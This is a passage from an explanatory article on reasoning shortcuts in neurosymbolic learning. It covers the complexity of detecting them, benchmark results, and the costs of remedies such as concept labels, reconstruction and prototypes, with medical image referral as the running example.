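Whether a rule set permits reasoning shortcuts depends on the rules and the combinations in the data, so a developer can check this before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies how hard the check is, treating it as a problem of matching the network's outputs one-to-one with concept names.

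In the simplest example, four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. One rule requires the first and fourth outputs to add up to 3, and another requires the same of the second and third. Eight ways of assigning the digits satisfy both rules, but only one is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts. An expert could identify the intended assignment by giving the correct digits for two well-chosen outputs.

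They prove that deciding whether a rule set is free of such shortcuts is *coNP-complete*, even when the intended naming is known. A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, that proof is an alternative naming that satisfies all the rules. A "yes" means that no such naming exists, and there may be no short proof of that. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a method that was fast for every rule set would make all of those problems fast to solve. Most computer scientists think this is impossible.

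A simpler check is to swap two names at a time and see whether the rules still hold. If they hold after a swap, there is a shortcut. Finding no such swap doesn't rule out a shortcut, because some rule sets forbid every two-name swap but still allow three names to rotate.

The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular rule set may still be easy. Takemura and colleagues' program took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. They also tested a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, rules it out by fixing one output to its true name, and repeats. The table shows four of the eight tasks.

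| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any naming | Shortcuts, one name per output | Outputs fixed to remove all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, digits 0–4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic, digits 0–9 | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

In the arithmetic tasks, the rules left so little ambiguity that fixing one or two names removed it. For the shapes and driving scenes, the procedure had to fix every output, so the rules saved no labelling. On another driving task, it did not remove every shortcut. These harder tasks may be less ambiguous in practice, because Takemura and colleagues gave the program only two to eight made-up examples of each, and a full training set could rule out many more namings.

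Medical rules such as the referral rule are more like the driving rule than the arithmetic example. Knowing the sum of two digits limits what each digit can be, but under the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", knowing that the car should stop doesn't show which of the two was present.

### Correct labels with wrong concepts

The published examples allow a direct comparison of labels and concepts. Each row of this table describes a solution that fits its task exactly. Takemura and colleagues give the example with four sums, and Marconato and colleagues give the others.

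| Task | What the model has learned | Labels correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | Reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 digits |
| Four sums of digits from 0 to 4 | Reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 digits |
| Whether two binary digits differ | Reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 digits |
| Stop for a pedestrian or a red light | Exchanges the two | 4 of 4 situations | 2 of 4 situations |

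Training could reach these solutions, but they were not measured in trained networks. Marconato and colleagues do cite many benchmark studies in which ordinary training produced reasoning shortcuts.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) measured how well trained models identified concepts. They tested DeepProbLog, an established system that connects a neural network to a logic program. On a digit-addition task, its average concept F1 was 4%, lower than random guessing among ten digits would give. This suggests that the network consistently mislabeled digits or gave several digits the same label. On a task about patterns of shapes, the score was 25%.

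### Remedies and what they cost

The referral rule makes it simple to compare remedies. The table shows how many of the 27 readings remain after each one is applied, assuming the model meets the added requirement perfectly.

| Added to the referral decisions | Readings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Haemorrhage labels | 4 |
| Labels for both lesions | 1 |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 |
| A second task: are both lesions present? | 4 |
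| Haemorrhage labels and reconstruction | 2 |

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but the labels must cover the right patients. If experts labelled both lesions, but only in patients who had just one kind, a flexible network could still misread patients who had both, and three readings would remain possible. In the worst case, experts have to label examples of every combination of findings, and the number of combinations doubles with each added finding. A general vision-language model could supply cheaper labels, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models get some basic visual concepts wrong.

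*Reconstruction* requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts. This rules out any reading that merges two different combinations of concepts, because the second network would receive the same input for both and couldn't redraw each correctly. It can't rule out a reading that consistently swaps the concepts' names. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. Reconstruction works best on images such as handwritten digits, where each concept has a distinct shape. A retinal photograph contains far more than two lesions, so a network can't redraw it from two findings. If the network also received the rest of the image's content, it might no longer need the findings.

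Training on several tasks that share the same concepts helps if the tasks restrict the concepts in different ways. In the referral example, a model given a second task of detecting whether both lesions are present could still swap their names, because that task also treats the two lesions alike. A second diagnosis that depended on exudates alone would prevent the swap.

It is easy to misjudge which tasks are enough to rule out the wrong readings. In the first example in the table of wrong concepts, 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the two sums. If the products, 20 and 6, must also be correct, four readings remain, not one as Marconato and colleagues state, because swapping 4 with 5 or 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products. Combining the sums with a task that compares the two digits in each pair leaves 15. Only all three tasks together leave one reading, and each task needs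 its own labels.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use *prototypes*, which need very few concept labels. Their network turns each image x into a list of numbers, z. The prototype μ_c for concept c is the average of these lists over a few labelled examples, and the probability of the concept depends on how close a new image is to it:

P(c | x) = exp(−‖z − μ_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − μ_c′‖²), adding over all the alternatives c′.

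Training on the rule then moves unlabelled images towards prototypes that satisfy it, and closer prototypes have more influence. With one labelled example per concept, concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on the digits and from 25% to 94% on the shapes.

The guarantee that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster. Images of digits do this readily, but medical images may not. A small haemorrhage changes little in a photograph, and two patients' images may differ much more in colour or sharpness. If the only labelled example of a haemorrhage came from an unusual camera, its prototype could represent the camera as much as the lesion.

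Other methods are cheaper because they need no concept labels. One encourages the model to use all the concepts about equally often, and another discourages it from being very confident. Neither guarantees that the concepts will have their intended meanings. A developer can also add rules, such as one that red and green lights never appear together, which helps the model distinguish red lights from pedestrians. In medicine, the extra rule would have to be true of patients, and there may be no such rule that separates the findings.

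Training the model first and then asking an expert what each finding means works only if the model has learned the right distinctions under the wrong names. In the referral example, renaming the findings repairs just one of the 26 shortcuts, the straight exchange.

If shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different solutions. The networks tend to agree on concepts that the task determines and disagree on the rest. An expert can then label the concepts they disagree on.

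The method has to average the networks' complete predictions, not each finding separately. Suppose one network reports only a haemorrhage and another only an exudate, and each gives a referral probability of 1. Averaging the findings separately gives each finding a probability of 0.5, and the formula for the referral rule then gives a referral probability of only 0.75.

### Which medical systems are exposed

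A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no demonstration of a reasoning shortcut in a model that applies logical rules to medical images, though earlier papers or medical journals may contain one. The closest match was NeRD, a skin-lesion system by Yang and colleagues. Its experiments covered diagnosis, concept accuracy, expert ratings and manual corrections. The evidence that ordinary training leads to reasoning shortcuts therefore comes from digits, shapes and driving scenes.

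Han and Kim's heart model, which used a formula instead of a logical rule, failed in a very similar way. The remedy was again to train on the true values of the concepts.

Most of the other systems described so far, including IDx-DR and the Moorfields system, have labels for their findings. Training on such labels would penalise a network for calling a haemorrhage an exudate. Labels protect the rule-based chest X-ray systems less firmly, because software took XpertCausal's findings from the same reports as its diagnoses. In the knee X-ray models, joint training with a very low weight on the findings would remove most of the protection. Labels also fail to protect a model if two findings always occur together, as with Furby and colleagues' playing cards.

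Learning the diagnosis layer as well adds another ambiguity, because the concepts and the rule can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels can make the concepts in such models accurate even when the model doesn't learn the right rule. The version of XpertCausal that learned its own links had labelled findings but still linked pneumothorax to "unremarkable".

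The risk would be greatest for a system that a hospital built from diagnosis codes and a published guideline because it had no budget for labelling findings. The risk also applies to any finding that developers add to an existing model without labelling it. Before relying on such findings, a hospital could have experts mark them on a sample of images that includes patients who have each finding without the others.
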